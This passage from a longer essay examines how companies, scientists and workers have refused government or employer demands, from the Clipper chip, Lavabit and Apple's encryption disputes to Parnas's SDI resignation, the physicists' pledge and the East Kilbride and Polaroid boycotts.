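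Blaze was in an awkward position because his employer was selling the device. The NSA gave him a card with a related chip and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. In 1994 he showed that the chip's check on whether the block of data was genuine was weak. A user could send a block that passed the check but was useless to investigators, and still use the strong encryption. His managers defended his right to publish. NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its "basic design objective", because it gave users secure calls while allowing lawful wiretaps.

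Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to Clipper. It embarrassed the government, but escrow continued in other forms for about three more years. Blaze thinks he may have hastened the end of a scheme that would have failed anyway.

#### Export licences

Export controls gave the American government a more effective way to limit encryption than persuasion. Until 1996, American law classed encryption as a munition. A company could sell strong encryption at home but needed a licence to export it, and officials usually refused licences for keys longer than 40 bits. Making two versions of a product was expensive, so many companies sold the weak one everywhere. This weakened the encryption available to Americans, even though no law restricted its sale within the country.

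In October 1996 the administration offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a revised escrow scheme in which private firms could hold the keys. Companies that accepted had to show progress every six months or risk losing their export licences. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and the encryption company RSA, formed an alliance to work on key recovery, and the alliance grew to more than fifty companies.

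Several of these companies had opposed Clipper, and they may never have intended to deliver what they promised. RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, said the scheme would at least let companies use what governments would allow. Less than a year later, he wrote in the *New York Times* that it would be like giving the government the keys to everyone's lives.

Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute to find out why the government gave up. They concluded that the main reason was industry's argument that foreigners would not buy products the American government could unlock. The sample was small, and several interviewees had worked for technology companies or campaign groups. But Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, also called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor", and William Reinsch,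 the official in charge of export controls, called its resistance important. Only Richard George, a former NSA technical director, did not see industry as a big influence. He gave more weight to court rulings and public anger.

In 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow, and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, declined to endorse it. That strengthened the companies' case about foreign sales. In September 1999 the White House removed nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption.

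The refusal to adopt Clipper was the most successful in this history, but conscience played a modest part in it. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer when Clipper was announced, thought privacy groups would probably have lost without Silicon Valley's help. The companies also refused together, so the government had no willing competitor to turn to.

### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

In January 1991 Senator Joe Biden added a passage to an anti-terrorism bill urging communications companies to ensure that the government could obtain readable messages when the law allowed. The proposal failed, but it prompted Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, to rush out Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, although Zimmermann said he had shared the program only with Americans.

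Exporting encryption without a licence was a federal crime. US Customs opened a formal investigation of PGP in 1993, two months before the Clipper announcement. Jarvis and Martin suspect that officials wanted to remove an obstacle to escrow, but their only evidence is the timing. In January 1996, federal prosecutors in California announced they would not bring charges. They gave no reason, so the case did not settle whether posting software online counted as exporting it.

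The export rules had become hard to defend by then. The State Department let anyone export a printed book of encryption code by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, but not a floppy disk of the same code. In 1995 MIT Press took advantage of this by publishing PGP's code as a book.

No official had asked Zimmermann to weaken PGP, so he was refusing in advance. He told the Senate in 1996 that democracies sometimes elect very bad people, and that a government with the wrong technology could watch everyone who opposed it. He thought it would be too late to refuse once such people were in power. Dow's president, H. D. Doan, had reasoned the other way in 1967, when he promised to stop supporting the government if despots took it over.

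PGP had little direct effect on policy. It was so hard to use that few people outside technical circles adopted it. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had advised the FBI, told Jarvis and Martin that it had "no impact at all" on the end of escrow. But the government could not have undone its release. Even if Zimmermann had been convicted, he could not have recalled the copies already in circulation, and users did not depend on him to keep them working.

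### Lavabit

Lavabit was a small email service in Texas with about 400,000 users. Its owner, Ladar Levison, had designed it so that no one could read paying customers' stored messages without their passwords. On June 28, 2013, a federal court ordered Lavabit to help the FBI record in real time whom one customer was writing to and when. The court sealed the customer's name, but a redaction error in a document released in 2016 confirmed that it was Edward Snowden, who had just leaked NSA secrets.

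Levison had complied with earlier court orders about individual customers, so he was not objecting to all surveillance. This time the data the FBI wanted was encrypted as it travelled between customers and Lavabit, and agents asked for the private keys. Those keys protected every customer's connection, so anyone who had them could read passwords and messages as they arrived. Prosecutors promised that a filter would discard everything except the target's data.

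In July Levison offered to collect the target's data himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the 60-day order. The government refused because it wanted the information in real time and did not want to depend on him to gather it. On August 1 Judge Claude Hilton ordered him to surrender the keys. Levison delivered them the next day on 11 pages of print so tiny that the FBI could barely read it. Hilton then fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied an electronic copy.

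Two days later Levison did so, and on August 8 he closed the company. He told customers that he would not become "complicit in crimes against the American people", but the sealed orders prevented him from explaining further. The next day Silent Circle, which Zimmermann had co-founded, shut down its own email service and destroyed the data, although no government had yet demanded anything from the company.

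In April 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding against Levison and Lavabit without deciding whether the government may demand a company's master keys to investigate one customer. Lavabit mainly argued that the law on recording who contacts whom did not cover encryption keys, but it had not made that argument before Hilton. At an early hearing, Levison, who had no lawyer, told Hilton that he objected to handing over the keys because it would expose all of his traffic. The appeals judges treated this as a statement of his preferences, not a legal argument.

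By refusing, Levison lost a business he had spent nearly ten years building. His refusal stopped the FBI from monitoring later Lavabit traffic, but it also cut off hundreds of thousands of people who had nothing to do with the case. His printout probably hurt him too, because it made a serious objection look like a prank. Larger companies can hire lawyers at the start and rarely have to choose between complying and closing.

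### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that the county, the husband's employer, had issued to him. Apple gave investigators the data it held from the phone's online backups, but the most recent was about six weeks old. A passcode locked the phone itself, which might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

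On February 16, 2016, federal magistrate judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write software that would turn off an iPhone's automatic erasure, remove the delays between passcode guesses, and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possibilities, so a computer could then find it quickly. The FBI needed Apple's help because iPhones accept only system software that carries Apple's digital signature.

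Pym relied on the All Writs Act, the statute the Supreme Court had applied to New York Telephone in 1977. Apple answered that the telephone company only had to lend a service it already provided, while Apple would have to create a product it considered dangerous. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. That was a small amount of labour for a company of its size, so its argument about burden depended mainly on the consequences it predicted. It argued that police across the country would bring more phones, other governments would want the same software, and criminals might steal it.

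Apple also argued that Congress had considered this question and chosen not to give the government such a power. A 1994 law requires telephone carriers to open their networks to lawful wiretaps but does not require them to decrypt messages when they lack the key. Kehl and colleagues count this exception as a victory for encryption's supporters in the 1990s. Apple added that code is speech, so the government could not force the company to write it. In an open letter, quoted in National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026), chief executive Tim Cook objected that the engineers who had protected Apple's customers would have to "make our users less safe".

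Apple's motives for refusing were probably mixed. The Justice Department said Apple's real concern was its "business model and public brand marketing strategy". Apple did advertise privacy as a reason to buy its phones, and the Snowden leaks had made foreign customers suspicious of American companies. But opposing the FBI over a terrorist's phone also risked making the company unpopular.

On February 29, James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, ruled for Apple in a separate case about a drug dealer's iPhone. The phone ran older software that Apple could get past without writing new code, and Apple had helped with about 70 similar requests before. Orenstein still held that the All Writs Act could not give the government a power that Congress had considered but not granted. In weighing the burden on Apple, he also thought it fair to consider "the kind of corporation it aspires to be".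 Few judges have come closer to treating a company's values as a reason to excuse it from helping the government. His ruling did not bind Pym or any other judge.

Pym never had to answer him. On March 21, the day before her hearing, the government said an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it withdrew the case. The FBI reportedly paid about $900,000 for the method and found little of use on the phone. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had not checked thoroughly with its own technical staff before telling the court that only Apple could help. One of the bureau's contractors had almost finished a solution when the case began.

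After Apple refused, the government therefore turned to someone else, much as it did after Henry Ford refused in 1940. It got into the phone, but it did not get a precedent, or software that Apple would have had to maintain for the next request. National Law Review argues that the episode showed practical limits on the government's power to change a product's security. That is true, but the FBI's tool worked on an old model of phone. If the government had found no other way in, it would have had more reason to keep pressing Apple.

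### Companies that cooperated

#### Crypto AG

For much of the twentieth century, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. From the 1950s, its founder, Boris Hagelin, had an informal understanding with American intelligence about which countries could buy his best machines. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the details in February 2020, using classified histories of the operation.

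The agencies had the machines designed so that messages looked secure but American and German codebreakers could read them. In the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded reportedly came from these machines. Hagelin cooperated as a supplier until 1970. After that, the agencies owned the company, and only a few people at the top could have refused on its behalf.

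Most employees did not know, but some worked it out. Peter Frutiger, an engineer, made several trips to Damascus to deal with Syrian complaints about the machines and fixed weaknesses without his bosses' permission. The company fired him in 1977. This annoyed the CIA, which would have preferred to keep him employed and quiet.

The next year Crypto AG hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom the NSA considered too bright to stay unaware for long. She and colleagues found flaws in the company's designs, and she produced a much stronger one. The factory built 50 machines with it before executives intervened. The company sold those machines to banks and went back to weak designs for governments.

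A salesman, Hans Bühler, fared worse. Iran arrested him in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying, although he knew nothing about the agencies' involvement. The company paid $1 million for his release, then dismissed him and tried to make him repay the money. After Bühler told his story to the press, several governments, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran kept buying from the company. The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1993 because it feared exposure.

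The CIA continued the operation until it sold off the business in 2018. The full revelations of 2020 mostly hurt a Swedish entrepreneur who had bought the company's international business and said he had known nothing about the operation. Switzerland suspended his export licences, and he had to dismiss most of the staff.

#### RSA's $10 million contract

RSA had led the campaign against Clipper, and Bidzos had planned strategy with Microsoft's Bill Gates. By the mid-2000s Bidzos no longer ran the company, and RSA's dealings with the NSA had become friendlier. BSAFE, RSA's toolkit for software developers, generated the random numbers that encryption keys are made from. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. As the default way to generate them, RSA chose Dual EC, a method the NSA had written. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain values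 in Dual EC could have kept a secret that let them predict its output.

In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had deliberately created the weakness. That December Reuters reported that the agency had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. The sum was more than a third of what the responsible division had earned the previous year.

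RSA categorically denied entering a secret contract to put a known flawed generator in its products. It said it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and had kept it because NIST had approved it. RSA told customers to stop using Dual EC once NIST gave the same advice in 2013.

RSA did not deny receiving the money. Its answer and the Reuters story can both be true if the company took the contract without understanding what the NSA wanted. That is plausible for 2004, but it does not adequately explain why RSA left Dual EC as the default for six years after the 2007 warning.

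Several researchers withdrew from speaking at RSA's annual conference in 2014, but there is little evidence that the company lost much business. Dual EC also harmed others, because a back door meant only for the NSA made it easy for someone else to add their own. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that intruders had tampered with its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruders had changed a value in Juniper's version of Dual EC, apparently so that they could read traffic passing through the firewalls.

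Exposure hurt cooperating firms less than critics tend to suggest. Crypto AG earned money for its secret owners for decades, and RSA survived. AT&T faced calls for a boycott over Clipper, and few people wanted the product. The penalties for refusing usually came at once, as Levison found, while those for secret cooperation came years later, if at all. An executive who cared only about profit might reasonably have cooperated and hoped to keep it secret.

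### Britain's secret demand on Apple

Apple holds the keys to much of what its customers store on iCloud, its online storage service. In 2022 it introduced an option called Advanced Data Protection, which leaves the keys only on the customer's devices. Two years earlier, Reuters had reported that Apple dropped a similar plan after the FBI complained, though it was unclear whether the complaint was the reason.

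British law allows the government to give a company a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly given Apple a notice requiring access to encrypted accounts around the world. On February 21 Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud, to new users in Britain, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Data Encryption Changes in the UK Explained* (2025).

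Apple said the change affected ten kinds of data, including photos, notes and device backups. iMessage, health data and stored passwords remained end-to-end encrypted. The company repeated that it had never built a back door and never would. It could not switch the feature off for existing users, who would eventually have to turn it off themselves to keep their accounts.

Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October, the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new notice in September that covered only British users.

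The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026, according to the November 19 ruling by the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). In the ruling, the judges confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a summary by the privacy site anoni.net, they inferred that officials had authorised the press briefings that revealed the notice, so hostile states would learn little from confirmation. The judges agreed to keep the notice's contents secret for now.

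The ruling did not settle whether the notice is lawful. Apple argues that the law does not let ministers regulate the security a company offers its customers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than necessary. The tribunal expects to hear those arguments in the first half of 2027. In late November 2026, new customers in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection, and Apple had set no deadline for existing users to turn it off.

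The secrecy made it hard for Apple to explain its refusal. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president but not Congress. The British government could speak more freely after the ruling. In Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026), a government spokesperson said that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police, and that such decisions should be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

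Martin thinks Apple in effect complied by withdrawing the feature. That seems right for new British customers, because Apple can now unlock their backups for the police. It is less clear for people who had already turned the feature on, and Apple's second claim suggests that the notice still requires something Apple is unwilling to do. Apple kept its promise not to build a back door, but many of its British customers ended up with less protection.

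### Refusal built into the product

Dow or Occidental could have reversed its decision about a sale overnight, but a company that has designed its product so that it doesn't hold the keys cannot later choose to unlock data its customers have already locked. Nor can a later chief executive, a bribed employee or a thief who breaks into its servers. Jarvis and Martin call this "technological unilateralism", a term they borrow from the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. A government that wants access must then order the company to redesign its product, which is unusual, affects everyone who uses it and is harder to keep quiet than a routine order to produce one customer's data.

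How well encryption protects against government demands depends on its design. Levison could not read his customers' stored messages, but he held keys that would have let the FBI capture their passwords. Apple could not read the San Bernardino phone, but it could sign software that would have helped the FBI guess the passcode. Because both companies could still help, they had to refuse by saying no to a judge. PGP came closer to a complete refusal because people could use the program without going through a company.

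A government can also restrict how encryption is designed. American law lets carriers offer encryption they cannot undo, which helped Apple in 2016. British law may not, which is why Apple had to withdraw its encryption feature rather than report that it had no keys. In the 1990s, governments similarly used export licences to influence what companies built before any investigation began.

The main moral objection is that encryption blocks every request alike. Occidental could refuse to sell thionyl chloride for nerve gas and still sell it to pesticide makers, but a company without keys cannot help a detective looking for a kidnapped child, even if it wants to and a judge has approved the search. The British government's complaint about boardrooms is strong here, because a few engineers have decided what evidence courts in every country can obtain.

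Companies reply that they cannot build a way in that only honest police will use, and the misuse of Dual EC supports this claim. Investigators also have other methods, such as searching a suspect's devices or, as in San Bernardino, paying someone to break in. Blaze pointed out that American authorities reported 3,194 wiretaps in 2010 and encountered encryption in six, and it never kept them from the evidence. Those figures predate the spread of end-to-end encryption to ordinary messaging, so they probably understate the problem today. Baker, the former NSA lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that the harm from criminals using unbreakable encryption was only beginning to appear. Breaking into devices one at a time is slow and expensive, which makes mass surveillance harder but also means that some justified searches will fail.

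## Can engineers and scientists refuse weapons work on their own?

An engineer can refuse to work on a weapon even when the employer has accepted the contract. But the employer can usually give the work to someone else and may dismiss the person who objected, as Crypto AG dismissed Peter Frutiger. One person's refusal therefore rarely hinders a weapons programme, and those who made the best-known refusals were partly trying to persuade others.

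### Norbert Wiener's letter

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on predicting an aircraft's path so that anti-aircraft guns could hit it. After the war, a research scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked for a paper Wiener had written for the government. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947).

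Scientists customarily gave information to anyone who seriously wanted it, but Wiener thought the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that this was no longer "a necessarily innocent act". In his view, the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He believed that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He also believed that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, so he would share responsibility for those deaths if he supplied the paper.

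His claim about missiles was too sweeping, since armed forces later used guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and hit single military targets. But his claim about responsibility does not depend on the one about missiles. A scientist who can foresee how a customer will use an idea has some duty to consider that use before handing the idea over.

Wiener admitted that he could not keep the paper from the company, because the government organisation that owned it was free to supply a copy. He could "only protest pro forma", but he was glad of the chance to raise the moral question, and he sent the letter to other scientists so that they could make their own decisions. He also said that he did not expect to publish any future work that "irresponsible militarists" might use to do damage. This was a larger commitment, because he could withhold work that the government did not yet have. It also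 meant censoring science, which he disliked when the military did it. He replied to this objection that he would not accept a censorship in which he had no part.

### David Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, researched ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight with weapons on the ground and in orbit. In 1985 the Pentagon office running it appointed David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, to a panel on the computing the defence system would need. The post paid $1,000 a day, according to *“Star Wars” Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002).

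Parnas resigned on June 28, 1985, after one meeting. His letter is in a folder of White House papers, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *CHRON September 1985 (3)* (1985). He wrote that he could not "in good conscience, accept further payment for useless effort". He had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft, and he said he did not object to weapons development in general.

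#### Why he thought nobody could trust the software

Parnas sent eight short essays with the letter and later published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). They begin by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In a well-designed mechanical system, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so a few tests reveal a lot about untested cases, but a program can work in a million cases and fail completely in the next one. Computer hardware also has a vast number of possible states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively, and large programs seldom have this kind of repetition.

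Most software becomes reliable through use, as people find mistakes and programmers correct them. Parnas described programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships to fix software, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks used in Vietnam. He thought this would be impossible for SDI, because nobody could test the software under realistic conditions beforehand and the war would end before anyone could fix a mistake. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys, and the Soviet Union could change the characteristics of both on the day it attacked. The software would also run on a network of computers and sensors, some of which the attack might destroy.

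He concluded that even if programmers somehow got the program right, they would have no good reason to believe they had. This is a narrower claim than saying nobody could write it.

Parnas also considered the remedies others proposed. Better engineering methods reduced errors, but they worked best for people who had built similar systems, and nobody had built one like SDI. The artificial intelligence of the time relied heavily on rules of thumb taken from human experts, which he thought made programs fail unpredictably. The mathematical proofs of correctness he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Computers can now check far longer proofs, but his other objection still holds. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification for SDI would rest on guesses about Soviet weapons.

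#### The replies

One reply, the draft *Statement on SDI* (1985), denied that computer science set any "inherent limitations on software reliability". It is kept in the SAILDART archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, and its file name includes the initials JMC, probably for John McCarthy, the laboratory's founder. The draft pointed out that AT&T's telephone switching program had close to 50 million lines and worked, and it accused critics of exaggerating their expertise to help a political cause.

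Parnas's case depended mainly on the lack of realistic tests, though the draft is right that no theorem limits the length of a correct program. AT&T could test its software on real calls and correct it over many years, and its customers were not designing their calls to defeat it.

The rest of the panel gave a stronger answer that December, in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). After 17 days of meetings, the panel concluded that hardware and software technologies that "could be developed within the next several years" would be good enough. It shared some of Parnas's concerns, calling the control of the battle the "paramount strategic defense problem" and accepting that software faced "inflexible limits" on complexity and reliability. It wanted to avoid those limits by redesigning the defence as groups of weapons that needed little coordination. The software would then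 be simpler, and tests of a few groups would show roughly how the full system would perform.

Dividing the weapons into small groups is a good answer to the problem of size, but it does less to resolve uncertainty about the enemy. Engineers testing one group would still have to guess what the Soviet decoys looked like, and a wrong guess could make every group fail at once.

Bowyer, a computer scientist, compared the two positions using a 1985 debate at MIT between Parnas and Charles Seitz, a panel member who had stayed. He judged Parnas's technical argument essentially correct and thought Seitz had not refuted it. His judgment seems right for the shield Reagan described. But the Eastport Study Group did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect. It thought they could still make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed, and a defence that nobody fully trusted might do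 that. Parnas's argument is also weaker for a defence meant to stop a few missiles from a small country, because engineers could give it a lot of spare capacity.

#### Useless or wrong?

A simple way to classify objections to weapons work is by whether they would still hold if the weapon worked perfectly. Wiener's would, because a more effective missile could kill more civilians. The objection in Parnas's letter would not, because it depended on the system failing. It was still partly moral, since he thought it dishonest to take public money for a system he was sure would fail. Some colleagues had told him privately that the software was impossible but that the programme might pay for good research. He replied that Americans were paying because someone had offered them hope of protection.

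By 1987 Parnas also had broader moral objections, though he remained a selective objector. He told the Canadian *Peace Magazine*, in an interview titled *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), that he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country. He no longer wanted contracts with the American military, which he did not consider "a force for security in the world". He would still consider helping smaller countries, and he approved of weapons precise enough to spare civilians.

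Officials can check a technical objection even if they don't share the objector's morals. Jack Matlock, a National Security Council official, sent Parnas's letter and several of the essays to his superior John Poindexter in September 1985, noting Poindexter's "particular interest in the software aspects" of SDI. But officials can also treat a technical objection as a problem for more research to solve, as the panel did when it recommended a different design and further work.

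Parnas was the first scientist known to have quit after being hired by the SDI office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. Other scientists thought he had acted too hastily, since the panel existed to find problems and try to solve them. Their criticism is reasonable, given that he left after one meeting, but dissenting inside the panel would have attracted far less attention. He expected to lose all his military contracts but did not.

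### The physicists' pledge

In June 1985, the month Parnas resigned, physicists at Cornell began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. It soon merged with a similar petition from the University of Illinois. By May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. By the organisers' count, a majority had signed in 59 physics departments. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by September 1985.

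By October 1986 nearly 7,000 people had signed, including almost 60 percent of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments. These are the organisers' figures, reported in a newspaper article quoted alongside the UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985), a similar protest by computer scientists.

In the pledge, whose text the American Physical Society (APS) has published, the signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous". They argued that scientists who took the money would lend their universities' names to a dubious programme and help it win support in Congress. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, told Physics Today that every funding application would carry an "implicit scientific endorsement". The signers therefore hoped to make SDI less respectable as well as to deny it their labour.

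Many scientists objected to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on both technical and moral grounds. Sheldon Glashow, a Harvard physicist, called SDI a danger to peace, but he told Physics Today that physicists saw the idea of a foolproof defence more as an insult to their scientific judgment than to their morals. A survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society suggests that their objection was not to weapons in general. Respondents considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 percent, but more of them approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine and the cruise missile.

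The same survey, which SDI's opponents at the Union of Concerned Scientists had commissioned, found that physicists favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77 to 21 percent. This was a difficulty for the pledge, which asked them to refuse all SDI money, including money for research that most of them supported. The pledge's organisers could reply that Congress would not distinguish this research from the rest of the programme, since officials were already using academic interest to promote SDI.

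Officials had evidence of that interest from a recruiting drive in spring 1985, which had brought about 3,000 inquiries from the scientific community. In The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star wars' stirs debate at colleges* (1985), Dwight Duston, of the SDI office that funded university research, dismissed the protest as coming from "two or three universities" and pointed to an "overwhelming response" to his latest request for proposals. The pledge later spread well beyond three universities, but the office could still find willing researchers. At Cornell itself, the director of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Another SDI official, Simon Worden, noted that very little of the programme was basic research anyway.

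The pledge did not stop SDI's funding from growing. In June 1986 Physics Today reported that SDI and the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of physics research even as more physicists signed. Congress raised SDI's budget from about $1.4 billion in fiscal year 1985 to more than $3 billion in 1987, though it gave less than Reagan requested. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, describes the result as a greatly expanded research programme rather than a working weapon. The scientists' criticism probably helped members of Congress who wanted to slow the growth, but the pledge's effect is hard to separate from the effects of Parnas's essays, arms control talks and SDI's cost.

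Scientists in government and industrial laboratories were less free to join. They rarely chose who paid for their work, so for some, signing would have meant promising to resign. More than 1,600 signed a milder letter asking the Senate to slow SDI's growth, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star wars' under the gun*, and many of them were working on SDI.

University scientists could refuse a grant and keep their jobs, though they took some risk. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that he was "not particularly interested" in funding people who spoke out against the department's aims.

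The pledge also put pressure on colleagues who disagreed. Jack Ruina, who was himself deeply worried about SDI's goals, urged "extreme caution" about such pressure in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*. His objection is weaker against the pledge, which bound only those who signed, than it would have been against a campus ban on SDI research, an early idea at Cornell that its supporters dropped. Still, a graduate student whose supervisor had signed may not have felt entirely free to disagree.

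### The Chilean engines at East Kilbride

On September 11, 1973, Hawker Hunter jets bombed the presidential palace in Santiago during the coup that brought General Augusto Pinochet to power. By then, a Rolls-Royce factory at East Kilbride, near Glasgow, was the only one in the world that serviced the Hunter's engines, according to Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018). A few days after the coup, Robert Somerville, a union representative and Communist, proposed a motion condemning the new regime, and union members passed it at a meeting at the factory.

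Many unions passed such motions, but workers at the Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride went further in 1974, when they refused to touch Chilean air force engines that had arrived for repair. Rolls-Royce, which the British government then owned, had not refused the job, so the workers were overriding their employer's decision as well as objecting to the Chilean government's actions.

The refusal lasted four years, until the engines disappeared from the factory overnight in 1978, according to The Herald (2018). But Workers' Liberty, a socialist group, says that managers, the Labour government and union officials eventually forced the workers to end the boycott. It says the workers then assembled the engines with loose bolts and left them outside, unprotected from rust. Both accounts can be true if the formal boycott ended before the engines disappeared. The film-maker Felipe Bustos Sierra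 later traced one of the engines to a Chilean scrapyard and brought it back to East Kilbride, according to *Nae Pasaran*, a Culture Matters article on his documentary.

It is less certain how many aircraft the boycott grounded. Left Foot Forward's *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years* (2015) puts it at half the air force, while Jacobin puts it at most of it. Both estimates may be too high, because both publications are sympathetic to the workers and an air force can keep some aircraft flying with parts from others. But if no other plant could service the engines, holding several for years must have reduced what the Hunters could do. The Chilean government evidently thought the boycott had mattered, because in 2015 it gave Somerville and two colleagues its highest honour for foreign civilians.

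The workers did not know any of this at the time. They could see only that the engines were not moving.

### Polaroid and South Africa's passbooks

Under apartheid, Black South Africans had to carry a passbook stating where they could live and work. Anyone caught without one risked a heavy fine or up to a month in jail. In 1970 Caroline Hunter, a young chemist at the camera company Polaroid, and her colleague Ken Williams came across evidence that Polaroid was supplying the system used for the passbook photographs. They spent two weeks of evenings in the library learning about South Africa, according to Science Friday's *How Two African-American Employees Exposed Polaroid’s Role In Apartheid South Africa*.

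The product was the ID-2, a machine that took two colour photographs and produced a plastic identity card in about 30 seconds. Science for the People's *Polaroid Fires Workers*, a sympathetic account from the time, connected the machine with 15 million passbooks. That figure is the article's count of people who had to carry passbooks, so it does not show how many of the photographs Polaroid's equipment took.

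Hunter and Williams formed the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement. It demanded that Polaroid publicly condemn apartheid and give its South African profits to African liberation movements. When managers refused to meet with the group, it called for a worldwide boycott on October 27, 1970, to last until Polaroid ended all sales in South Africa.

In January 1971 Polaroid announced what it called an experiment. It would stop selling to the South African government but continue its other business there for a trial year. It would also fund Black education and press its local distributor to pay and train Black workers better. This was a real concession on the use Hunter and Williams had objected to, but it fell far short of withdrawal. Polaroid fired Hunter soon afterwards, and Williams also left the company. The campaign continued, and that spring the group handed out pamphlets on Polaroid's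 grounds. Jelonnek (2019) reproduces one of them in a German study of the affair.

Polaroid extended the experiment beyond its first year. In November 1977 the *Boston Globe* reported that the distributor had secretly continued to sell to the government, and Polaroid ended its business in South Africa. The company had relied on a distributor with a financial reason to ignore its restrictions on how the product could be used. Hunter and Williams had been right to doubt that Polaroid could stay in the country and keep its products away from the state.

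South Africa kept its pass laws until 1986. Polaroid's departure probably did little to end them sooner, because other companies could supply cameras. The campaign had more influence on other businesses. The boycott and divestment movement grew to target General Motors and Barclays Bank, according to Democracy Now! (2013).

### What protects an employee who refuses

Most American employees work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Refusing an assignment is normally a lawful reason to dismiss someone, so a conscientious objector is protected only if an exception applies.

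#### Religious objectors

Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel at a foundry in Indiana. When his employer moved him to a department that built turrets for tanks, he looked for another job there, but every remaining department made weapons. He asked the company to lay him off, and when it refused he quit. Indiana denied him unemployment benefits. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the denial violated his right to practise his religion.

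The justices accepted Thomas's objection even though he had said he could help produce steel that might later go into weapons, and another Jehovah's Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with turret work. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that judges should not decide which believer had understood the faith correctly, or whether Thomas had drawn his line in a reasonable place. The military draft rules were less generous, giving no exemption to people who objected only to some wars.

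Justice William Rehnquist dissented. Princeton University's *Thomas v. Review Board* records his view that a state applying a general law for secular reasons did not have to adjust it to anyone's religious conscience. In 1990 the Court adopted a similar view for most general laws but left its decisions on unemployment benefits in place.

Thomas won benefits from the state of Indiana, but the ruling did not require the foundry to keep him, because the First Amendment does not bind private employers.

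A different law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, requires employers with at least 15 employees to accommodate religious practice unless this would cause undue hardship. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023) the Supreme Court held that hardship is undue only if the burden on the business is substantial, which made it harder for employers to refuse accommodation. A company with many civilian products could probably move a pacifist engineer to one of them. A factory that made only weapons would have a much better case for refusing to accommodate him, and Thomas might still have lost his job there.

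#### Secular objectors

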